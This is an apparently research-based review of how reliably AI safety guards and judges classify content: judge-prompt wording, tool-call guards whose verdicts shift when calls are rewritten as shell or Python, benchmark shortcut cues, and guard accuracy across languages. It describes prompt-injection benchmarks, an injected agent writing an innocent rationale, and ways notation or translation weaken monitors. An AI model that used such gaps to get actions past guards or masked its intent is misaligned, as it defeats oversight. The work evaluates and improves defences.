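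The judge's instructions are another source of error. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the version. Rewording alone, with the structure and framing held fixed, changed that rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. Results for copyright requests were by far the most sensitive to the instructions, while those for harassment requests did not change. DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe model, but the order of the models in the middle often depended on the wording. Zhang had no human labels to determine which version was most accurate.

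## The same tool call written as JSON, Python or shell

A paraphrase test depends on correctly judging whether the rewording kept the meaning. For an AI agent's actions, software can check this exactly. An agent acts by calling tools, such as a hotel-booking tool or a file-deletion tool. Each call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, so two texts with the same name and arguments describe the same action, even if they look different.

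### Guards that check an action before it runs

Some guards examine every tool call before it runs and block the ones they label unsafe. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guard, TS-Guard, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed call and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is malicious, whether a third party's attack led to the call, and how harmful the call is, scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

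Mou and colleagues assembled TS-Bench, a collection of single agent steps with safety labels, for training and testing. The test steps come from three sources. AgentDojo has ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with injected instructions in the emails and files the agent reads. AgentHarm has openly malicious requests and benign ones. ASB (Agent Security Bench) combines injected instructions with tools made for attacks.

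The harm from a false positive depends on what happens after the block. With GPT-4o as the agent and no guard, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 56 percent of the time and the agent completed 27 percent of the users' tasks. Ending the run whenever TS-Guard or an input filter raised an alarm cut attack success to 1 percent, but also cut completed tasks to 21 percent. Giving the agent TS-Guard's analysis and letting it choose another action stopped nearly as many attacks and raised completed tasks to 43 percent.

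Each step in TS-Bench has a fixed layout: the agent's "thought", the name of a tool, and the arguments in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Coding agents often have just one or two general tools that run whatever Python code or shell command the agent writes, so a hotel booking reaches the guard as a string inside the general tool's argument.

### Rewriting the notation and keeping the action

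Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether guards give the same verdict when only the notation changes. An invented hotel booking would look like this in each of their versions:

| Version | What the guard reads as the proposed action |
|---|---|
| Original | Thought: The user wants a room at Hotel Aurora. Action: `reserve_hotel`. Input: `{"hotel": "Hotel Aurora", "start_day": "2026-05-13"}` |
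| Python | Same thought. Action: `execute_python`. Input: `{"code": "reserve_hotel(hotel='Hotel Aurora', start_day='2026-05-13')"}` |
| Shell | Same thought. Action: `execute_bash`. Input: `{"command": "reserve_hotel --hotel 'Hotel Aurora' --start_day 2026-05-13"}` |
| Prose | Same thought, then: I will now book a room at Hotel Aurora starting on 2026-05-13. |
| No rationale | The original without the thought |

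A program produced the Python and shell versions, parsed each one back, and compared the recovered tool name and arguments with the original. All 6,764 steps with readable JSON arguments passed this check, so the correct verdict for each original also applies to its Python and shell versions without new labelling. It is less certain that the prose versions match the originals, because language models wrote them and did most of the checking.

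Of the 6,764 steps, 4,826 come from ASB, and only two guards judged those. The main comparison covers eleven guards on the other 1,938 steps, which come from AgentDojo and AgentHarm. The eleven guards use ten models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash appears twice, once with access to the user's request and once without.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two placebo edits. One adds a trailing space to the action, and the other adds the `execute_python` tool's definition to the list of available tools without changing the action. For each rewriting, they measured the percentage of verdicts that changed and subtracted the percentage that changed under the matching placebo. For example, 19.4 percent of TS-Guard's AgentDojo verdicts changed under the shell form and 3.8 percent under the placebo, a difference of 15.6 points.

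### Which guards changed their verdicts

Changing the format moved error rates by at most 3.4 points for the two guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger class as frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini's verdict on each of the 1,220 AgentDojo steps was the same in the original, Python and shell versions.

A guard can be stable and still inaccurate, as some guards were in the paraphrase tests. The flip rate of Qwen 3.8 27B, a general model with openly available weights, stayed within 0.2 points of its placebo rate under both code forms. But the model blocked 35 percent of the harmless AgentDojo steps and 46 percent of the harmless AgentHarm steps in their original form.

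Four of the five specialised agent guards changed much more. These are their approximate results on AgentDojo:

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked: original | Python | Shell | Recall: original → shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | 21% | 63% | 31% → 66% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 82% | 93% | 100% → 100% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 53% | 67% | 91% → 97% |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 13% | 29% | 88% → 95% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 5% | 4% | 99% → 99% |

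Writing the tool calls as shell commands raised the first four guards' false-positive rates by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard's rate rose from 7.8 to 29 percent, and it newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless steps. These rates are not adjusted for the placebo, but even if all of TS-Guard's placebo flips had been new false positives, they would explain at most about 5 of its 21 points.

Errors on single steps add up over a task. If an agent needs four harmless calls and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that TS-Guard allows them all falls from 72 to 25 percent. On ASB, which supplied part of TS-Guard's training data, the shell form raised its false-positive rate by even more, 37.8 percentage points.

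Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were built to judge whole plans or completed runs. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps, and all three performed poorly on the steps in their original notation. The results show that notation can change these guards' verdicts, but they are weak evidence of how well the guards perform in their intended use.

TS-Guard also caught more unsafe steps in shell form, possibly because it became stricter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reject this explanation because its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless steps passed, fell from 90.3 to 82.9 percent. The drop doesn't rule out the explanation, since lowering the threshold for flagging steps too far also reduces balanced accuracy.

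It is also unclear which part of the shell form causes the change. The rewriting changes both the syntax and the tool name, from `reserve_hotel` to `execute_bash`. The placebo cannot separate these effects, because its action still names the original tool. The Python form also goes through a general tool but added only 5.3 points to TS-Guard's false positives, so using a general tool is probably not the whole cause. A guard might still treat a shell tool as riskier than a Python one. Putting the same command under a neutral tool name would test this.

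### When the agent's reasoning is missing

Removing the agent's thought also changed verdicts, but the direction depended on the guard. Claude Sonnet 5's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points with no loss of recall. Demirkiran and Ernstberger attribute the drop to the removal of thoughts that repeat the injected instruction. False-positive rates rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG and, among general models, by 5.0 points for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 3.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

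Removing the thought leaves the action unchanged but takes away evidence about its purpose, so a flip here is less clearly an error than one caused by notation. Removing it lowered Gemini's recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points when Gemini also lacked the user's request, but did not reduce its recall when the request was available. Gemini therefore seems to infer intent from the thought when it has no better source, though nobody ran this test on the other guards.

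Relying on the thought is risky because the supervised agent writes it. An agent that has adopted an injected instruction may also write an innocent reason for following it.

### Why StepGuard's result does not settle the cause

The training data in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) make it harder to judge an action by its surroundings. A language model generated groups of four agent runs. One run contains an unsafe action. Two others share every step before that action, but in one the agent refuses to continue and in the other it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. The fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task.

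A classifier therefore cannot identify the unsafe run from the earlier steps or the set of available tools. This approach resembles the matched pairs of prompts used to train HaloGuard. Zheng and colleagues tested one part of it, the inclusion of harmless runs with the same tools. With the number of training examples held fixed, including these runs raised F1 on the AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2.

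They also adjusted the training to balance the two kinds of error. After supervised training, the guard was right on 91.1 percent of unsafe examples but only 69.3 percent of safe ones. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to whichever class currently had the lower accuracy. This brought accuracy to 86.4 percent on unsafe examples and 78.4 percent on safe ones. Reinforcement learning without this weighting left a wider gap, with 88.3 and 75.3 percent.

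Any of these choices could explain why StepGuard's error rates stayed the same under the shell form, and so could several other differences from TS-Guard. StepGuard started from a different base model, with 4 billion parameters, and trained on 7,000 examples compared with TS-Guard's 2,193. It may also have stayed stable because its training data included harmless shell commands. Zheng and colleagues chose 15 sensitive tools, including one called `shell_command`, and matched each unsafe use of these tools with an authorised use of the same tool.

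Four guards changed and one did not, but the guards differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. A better test would be to train the same base model with and without the contrasting runs, and with and without the shell examples, then give each version the rewritten steps.

StepGuard's individual verdicts were also less stable than its error rates. On AgentHarm, the shell form changed 10.5 percent of them, compared with 6.9 percent for the placebo, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. StepGuard also still uses tools as cues. Zheng and colleagues examined 307 of its false positives on five benchmarks and attributed 134 to harmless uses of sensitive tools.

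### Translating the call back first

If a guard works well on JSON calls, the operator can convert every call to JSON before the guard reads it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that converts their Python and shell versions back into the original step. The guard then receives the same text whichever notation the call was written in, so any remaining difference in its verdicts comes from randomness in the guard.

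This works because each string contains one call to a known tool with all its arguments written out. Real agent code is often more complicated. A script might read a list of addresses from a file and send an email to each, so the recipients do not appear in the code. A command might pass the output of one program to another, or download a second script and run it. No single JSON call corresponds to such a program, and its effects may depend on data that exist only when it runs.

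The operator must then decide what to do with code the parser cannot translate. Blocking all of it would disable much of what a coding agent does, while passing the raw string to the guard would bring back the original problem. A parser can also introduce a new weakness if it interprets a string differently from the shell, because the guard may then approve one action while the computer performs another.

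Demirkiran and Ernstberger present the parser as a practical version of an argument by Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. Li and Zhao locate the harm of an action in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted. The call `delete_user(7731)` looks the same whether or not the user wanted that account deleted. They therefore propose a mechanical check outside the model, which permits an action a only if

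auth(a) ⊆ A,

where auth(a) is the authority the action uses and A is the authority the user granted. If the user allowed the agent to read one folder, for instance, a call that reads the whole account fails the check, however the agent writes it.

This proposal does much more than a parser, which standardises the text but doesn't check permissions. It leaves two hard problems. Someone has to specify A, which Li and Zhao acknowledge is difficult for open-ended tasks. The check also requires determining what code will do, so for complex scripts it would have to run when the code tries to open a file or send a message, rather than when the agent proposes the script.

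Li and Zhao also claim that no amount of training on the text a model is given can make actions safe, because that text lacks the user's intent and the granted authority. This claim is too strong for guards that are given the user's request and the earlier steps. On AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 98 percent of the unsafe steps and blocked 1 percent of the harmless ones. How much this result proves depends on what AgentDojo's labels measure.

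### Cues in the benchmarks

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, propose an audit with three questions: whether a simple cue predicts the benchmark's labels, whether a guard's verdicts correlate with the cue, and whether editing the cue changes the verdicts. A "yes" to one question is a reason to investigate the next, but does not answer it.

For the AgentDojo steps, the tool's name predicts the label well, and 40 of the 51 tool names have the same label every time they occur. This is partly because of how Mou and colleagues labelled the data. They had GPT-4o sort the tools by whether they served the user's task or the injected one, and labelled a step unsafe if it served the injected task and changed something in the environment.

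Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that stores the most common label for each tool and ignores everything else. When the training and test steps came from the same mixture of domains, such as banking and travel, its F1 was .901. When they held out one domain at a time, F1 fell to .495.

The main reason for the drop is that 83 percent of the held-out steps used tools that were not in the table. It labelled all of these steps safe, so its F1 on them was zero. Even on tools that were in the table, its balanced accuracy was only 50.8 percent, about the same as guessing. A developer who trains and tests on a random split of these steps could therefore get a high score from a guard that has only memorised tool names. This cannot explain TS-Guard's score on AgentDojo, because TS-Guard was trained on data from other sources.

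Mou and colleagues labelled every AgentHarm step safe if the request was benign, and either unsafe or potentially unsafe if it was malicious. If potentially unsafe steps count as unsafe, 72 percent of the steps are unsafe, and a guard that blocks everything has an F1 of .836, not far below TS-Guard's .902.

Long harmful interactions also dominate the AgentHarm score. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps each, and the 125 harmless ones average 1.7. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every interaction the same weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell from .902 to .719. Its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 75.4 to 77.6 percent, so most of the fall in F1 reflects the smaller share of harmful examples rather than a failure of the guard.

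The same dataset also provides evidence that TS-Guard uses more than the call itself. Within each of 16 groups of steps, the tool and arguments were identical but the labels differed with the context. On a scale from 0 to 1, TS-Guard's harm scores averaged .92 in the unsafe contexts and .41 in the safe ones. The average was higher for the unsafe context in 11 groups and the same for both contexts in the other five.

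*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the injected text overwrites information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no defence could let the agent finish the task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agent-safety scores measure safety or mostly general ability.

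### Editing the cues

AgentDojo wraps injected text in INFORMATION tags. These tags occur in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Among the safe steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5 percent of those with the tags and 0.4 percent of those without. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rates were 11.2 and 0.7 percent. But steps with the tags also contain an injected instruction, which is a legitimate reason for caution, so the difference does not show that either guard responds to the tags themselves.

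Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore edited 64 steps that contained the tags, half of them safe. In one version, they renamed the tags UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT. In another, they replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code and kept its description. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing of the surrounding JSON. They ran each guard three times on every version, because the same input can produce different verdicts:

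| Edit | Safe steps blocked by Haiku 4.5 | Change in blocking, all steps: Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | | |
| Tags renamed | 36% | −8.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Tool names replaced | 76% | +11.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Spacing changed (placebo) | 50% | −1.6 points | +1.0 points |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false positives changed. Its accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent with the renamed tags and fell to 62 percent with the coded tool names. Each result came from a small number of steps. Renaming the tags lowered blocking on six and raised it on none, while replacing the tool names raised it on nine and lowered it on two.

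Nobody checked, without knowing which version was which, whether the edits preserved the meaning relevant to safety, and they may not have. The new tags explicitly label the content as untrusted, which could help a guard distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's. A tool with a meaningless name gives a careful reviewer less information and might reasonably arouse suspicion. The results show that Haiku's verdicts depend on these details, but not that the dependence is a mistake. The notation test supports a stronger conclusion because a program verified that every rewritten call performed the same action as the original.

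The effects on Haiku are also unlikely to be typical. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose it because, of seven guards, it had by far the largest gap between tagged and untagged safe steps. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its verdict on only 3 of the 64 steps when they renamed the tags, and on 3 of 63 when they replaced the tool names.

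## The same request in another language

When a request is translated from English to Hindi, a guard may change its verdict for three main reasons. The language itself may have predicted the label in the training data, as a word or a format can. The guard may interpret one of the languages poorly. Or the translation may have changed the request's meaning, and with it the correct verdict. A program can't rule out this last possibility, though it can check that a tool call in Python does the same thing as one in JSON.

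Error rates help to tell these apart. Take an invented guard that judges the same texts in English and in translation. The last column gives the chance that it scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 90% | 5% | 0.98 |
| Translation, language acts as a sign of harm | 98% | 20% | 0.98 |
| Translation, language acts as a sign of safety | 73% | 1% | 0.98 |
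| Translation, guard understands it poorly | 68% | 15% | 0.86 |
| Same, and the guard leans towards "harmless" | 35% | 3% | 0.86 |

If the language acts as a cue, all the scores move up or down together. The guard still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones as well as it does in English, so a separate threshold for that language restores the original error rates. If the guard handles the language poorly, harmful and harmless texts get more similar scores, and no threshold can restore those rates. Low recall appears in three of the rows, so it isn't enough to identify the cause.

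To show that the training data caused a shift in scores, a developer has to change the share of harmful texts in that language, retrain the guard and see whether the scores change. The developer also has to rule out a change of meaning in translation by having speakers of the language label the translations without seeing the originals.

### One set of conversations in 17 languages

PolyGuardPrompts, which Kumar and colleagues released in 2025 with a guard called PolyGuard, has the same conversations in 17 languages. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, count 1,709 conversations with a response label in each language, and 16.6 percent of the responses are harmful. Much of the material comes from translations of WildGuardMix, so each guard's F1 on the English WildGuardTest gives a rough baseline. These are the scores for responses that Lenin and colleagues compiled from several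 reports:

| Guard | WildGuardTest, English | PolyGuardPrompts, 17 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.5 | 65.7 | −3.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 53.4 | −13.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 75.4 | 63.5 | −11.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 77.5 | 69.5 | −8.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.9 | 74.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 78.9 | 77.6 | −1.3 |

On a slightly different version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B scored 80.0. Scores for prompts are higher, at 87.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 88.0 for the larger HaloGuard 1.0, but Llama Guard 3 scored only 68.0.

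Small score differences between guards mean little here, because the results depend on who ran the test. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same guards on the responses for their benchmark paper, *BABELSAFE*, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 57 instead of 74, and Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scored 71 instead of 78.

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly has the highest published score for classifying responses, 83.1. It has 0.8 billion parameters and scores a response while the chatbot is still writing it. It is a separate model from the English HaloGuard 2.0 and from HaloGuard 1.0, which classifies prompts. The 83.1 overstates its ability, because Lenin and colleagues generated part of its training data from its failures on PolyGuardPrompts. Before that step it scored 64.9, well below PolyGuard-Qwen.

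HaloGuard 2.0-Poly is the only one of these guards with separate published error rates by language:

| Language | Misses | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

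In Hindi, the guard misses about 63 of the 284 harmful responses, compared with 13 in English. Almost half of the Hindi responses it flags are harmless. A simple shift in scores cannot explain this, because both error rates rise. The guard must separate harmful from harmless text less well in Hindi, either because it processes Hindi poorly or because the translations are worse. Its training data include Hindi, so lack of exposure is not the reason. Lenin and colleagues do not report a check by Hindi speakers, which could show which explanation is right.

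At least one guard handles Hindi almost as well as English. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, report that their 4-billion-parameter guard for Indian languages, also called IndicGuard, has an F1 of 0.887 for Hindi prompts and 0.891 for English ones on its own test set. They trained and tested it on texts from the same collection and the same translation service, which probably raises its scores in every language.

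They don't report recall or false-positive rates separately by language. The only false-positive rate they report is zero, on harmless prompts from XSTest, but their percentages fit a test in which only one of 450 prompts counted as harmless. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The guard flagged about 263 prompts, so at least 63 of those must have been harmless, a false-positive rate of at least 25 percent.

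### Local rules

Translated benchmarks also carry over the original authors' idea of what is harmful. Zhao and colleagues instead based BabelSafe on 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote test items about those rules in the same language. The benchmark covers 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean, Turkish and Canadian French. Each setting has its own rules and items, so translation does not explain a gap between two languages.

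The simplest items are "seed" queries, which plainly break or respect a rule. "Refined" queries hide the same purpose in professional or bureaucratic wording, or mention something forbidden for a legitimate reason. The responses are deliberately borderline. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate:

| Guard | Seed queries | Refined queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
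| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% | 24% / 17% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99% / 6% | 97% / 19% | 49% / 0% |

The comparison is uneven because only the last two guards accept a written policy and so received the rule that applied to each item. The others classified items without it, even when the harm was, for example, a particular use of personal data that breaks a local regulation. Their low recall partly reflects different definitions of harm.

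BabelGuard, Zhao and colleagues' own guard, was also trained on queries about the same rules. When they left some rules out of its training and showed it those rules only at test time, its recall was 77 percent on seed queries, 72 percent on refined queries and 42 percent on responses. The last two figures are almost the same as GPT-OSS-Safeguard's.

The labels for the responses are also less certain. Language models assigned the labels, and individual human annotators agreed with 88 percent of them on seed queries but only 73 percent on responses.

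Language makes little difference to BabelGuard's F1, which ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 across languages on seed queries and from 0.62 to 0.68 on responses. Whether the item is a seed query or a response matters far more. But all 13 settings use languages with plenty of written text.

### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten languages that have much less text available. Its test cases started from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Other models wrote one conversation that follows the policy and one that breaks it, and Google Translate translated the output.

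The table gives F1 with everything in English, with only the conversation translated, and with both the conversation and the policy translated:

| Guard | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
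| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Abdullahi and colleagues show misses only in a chart and give no false-positive rates, but their F1 scores reflect both kinds of error. If half of the conversations break the policy, as their construction suggests, a guard that flags everything would have an F1 of about 67. CultureGuard, a multilingual guard from NVIDIA, scores no higher than that when both texts are in an African language.

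It nevertheless misses violations most often in English. It misses fewer in the African languages but has a lower F1 there, so it must flag many more harmless conversations in those languages. Abdullahi and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that multilingual training improves protection in other languages but weakens it in English. A guard that tends to flag unfamiliar text would produce the same pattern.

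NeMoGuard and Qwen3Guard err in the other direction and miss most violations. Half of the conversations are violations, so Qwen3Guard's F1 of 30.3 means that it catches between 18 and 36 percent of them. NeMoGuard catches at most 2 percent. An unfamiliar language therefore pushes some guards towards "harmful" and others towards "harmless". These data cannot show whether a guard learned this tendency from the labels in its training data or defaults to one answer when it cannot interpret the input well.

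*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) provides a second sign that Qwen3Guard is lenient in Swahili. Shin and Hwang used Qwen3Guard and Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model, to judge the safety of the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B. In Korean, Qwen3Guard classified 36.1 percent of the answers as unsafe and Gemma 37.8 percent. In Swahili, the figures were 14.7 percent for Qwen3Guard and 55.9 percent for Gemma. The answers had no human labels, so Gemma may have been too strict.

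Poor translation could explain some of UbuntuGuard's results. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to discard bad translations from the test set. To help set the cut-off, native speakers of four languages each checked 20 examples. Only 39 test conversations remained in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda. These two languages had the highest error rates across a selection of models when both texts were translated, 44 percent for Nyanja and 42 percent for Luganda, but Nyanja's figure is based on very few examples.

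The Ewe results are better evidence that poor understanding of the language causes errors. The translations had average quality scores above 95 percent, and the models misjudged 41 percent of the 345 remaining test conversations when the policy was in English. However, no Ewe speaker checked the translations.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. For model j, prompt i and language L,

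P(safe) = σ( αᵢ · [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | The model's general tendency to respond safely |
| δⱼL | How much safer or less safe this model is in language L than in English |
| βᵢ | The difficulty of the prompt in English |
| γL | The extra difficulty of language L for all models and prompts |
| τᵢL | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond everything else |
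| αᵢ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |
| σ | An S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability |

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For an invented model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = −1 and α = 1, the chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88 percent. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and Swahili is harder overall (γ = 0.3), the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82 percent. If this particular prompt is also harder in Swahili (τ = 0.5), the chance falls to σ(1), or 73 percent.

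The data alone cannot determine all these values, because raising γ by 0.1 and lowering every τ in that language by 0.1 gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and kept their τ values close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most of the other τ values towards zero unless the data strongly support nonzero values.

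Zhang and colleagues applied the model to 1.9 million responses to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The responses came from 61 configurations of 16 chat models, with up to four sampling settings per model, and GPT-5.2 judged them. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The 22 are not independent, because some share a model, but the proportion was about the same, 6 of 16, when they used one configuration per model.

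Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0 percent of the prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses showed a failure to understand the request, which can make a model look safe because it gives no useful answer. On XSafety, another multilingual set, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, this time including eight from GPT.

Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, τ, but most translations were adequate, and a bad one can still matter a great deal. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. The average gap was 0.58 for these 40 and 0.13 for good translations. One of the 40 changed hot-wiring a car to warming a car.

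Cultural differences may explain some of the other large gaps. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found that 12 contained a concept foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in the new language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another reference language, the 100 prompts with the largest gaps were only partly the same, so the list of extreme prompts also depends on the method.

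Zhang and colleagues measured chat models' refusals, not guards' verdicts. Their percentages cannot predict how often a guard misses harmful requests, because a chat model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, or miss the harm and give a vague answer that counts as safe. The results show that English is not always the safest language, so developers should test whether it is instead of assuming so. They also show that translation errors in MultiJail can distort any test that uses it, including tests of guards.

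Researchers could apply the same formula to guards by replacing "safe" with "flagged". On harmful prompts, a language cue and poor understanding would both change δ, so telling them apart would still require harmless prompts too.

### Translating the training data

If developers translate every training example into every language and keep its label, each language has the same share of harmful texts. The language then carries no information about the label, which removes the first of the three causes. The translations also give the guard training examples in each language.

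PolyGuard's training set, PolyGuardMix, has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, drawn from translations of WildGuardMix and real multilingual conversations. PolyGuard-Qwen was therefore trained partly on the same material as WildGuard, but in many languages rather than only English. It scores 10.6 points higher than WildGuard on PolyGuardPrompts responses. The two have different base models, so translation may not account for the whole gain.

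Training takes a modest amount of computing power. Lenin and colleagues trained the first stage of HaloGuard 2.0-Poly on 1.06 million PolyGuardMix conversations in 6.9 hours on two GPUs. Producing and checking the translations takes more work, and that work grows with each added language. Including a language also does not guarantee good results in it, as the Hindi results show.

### Training on a few languages

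In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to avoid most of that work. Their guard starts from XLM-R, a Meta text model trained on 100 languages. They translated MultiJail into all 100, averaged XLM-R's internal representations for each language, and grouped similar languages into eight clusters. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and trained the guard on translations of about 30,000 examples.

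The larger version of CREST, with 560 million parameters, has an average F1 of 86.3 in English over six test sets. In 11 languages absent from its safety training, including Hausa, Pashto and Georgian, the average is 84.8. Bansal and Mishra also compared transfer with direct training:

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Sindhi | 85.6 | 86.1 |

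Transfer from Hindi works as well as direct training here, without additional training for each language. The benefit of choosing a training language from the same cluster was less consistent. A guard trained on Hindi beat one trained on Chinese by 3.6 points on Indian languages, while the Chinese-trained guard led by only 0.8 points on East and Southeast Asian languages.

These averages probably make transfer look better than it is. Three of the six test sets, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam2K, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on them. In Javanese, CREST scores higher than in English on all three and lower on the three sets that include harmless prompts, so it seems to flag both harmful and harmless prompts more often in Javanese. On Aegis 2.0, which has both kinds of prompt, the average for the 11 new languages is 3.9 points below English,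 compared with 1.6 over all six sets.

IndicGuard loses more in languages it was not trained on. Its F1 on prompts averages 0.880 across its training languages, but ranges from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali across six others. The drop in Konkani is almost 13 points, though Bramhecha and colleagues describe the loss as about 4 to 8 percent.

### Translating the input

An operator can also translate each text into English and give it to an English guard. The CREST results include a direct comparison, although Bansal and Mishra do not present it as one. They tested CREST on IndicSafe, a set of texts in Indian languages with local safety labels, and on English translations of the same set:

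| Guard | Original languages | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| CREST, larger | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WalledGuard, English only | | 88.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | | 91.4 |

Translating the text before classifying it raised CREST's F1 by about 3 points. It also let the operator use a stronger guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, which scored almost 10 points higher on the translations than CREST did on the originals. These results come from one collection, without separate recall or false-positive rates, and may not hold for languages that machines translate badly.

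UbuntuGuard suggests an upper limit on what translating conversations into English could achieve. Its African-language conversations were translated from English, so a perfect translation back would restore the originals. GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B's F1 would then rise from 78.3 towards its English score of 97.3, though the English test set is not identical. Real translation would fall short of that. A simpler step is to leave the policy in English. Both GPT-OSS-Safeguard models scored higher with the English policy than with a translated one, but DynaGuard scored higher with the translated policy.

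Translating each text takes an additional model call, and neither study reports its price or delay. The delay matters most for guards like HaloGuard 2.0, which score each word as it appears, because a translator usually has to wait for a whole sentence. A mistranslation can also remove the harmful meaning before the text reaches the guard, as with the car that needed warming.

### Prompts that mix languages

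Many people switch languages within a message, but guards are usually trained on texts that are each in one language. Lenin and colleagues list this as a limitation of HaloGuard 2.0. The main public test is CSRT, a set of 315 harmful prompts that each combine several languages. On it, Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 93.2 for the smaller CREST, 90.6 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3.

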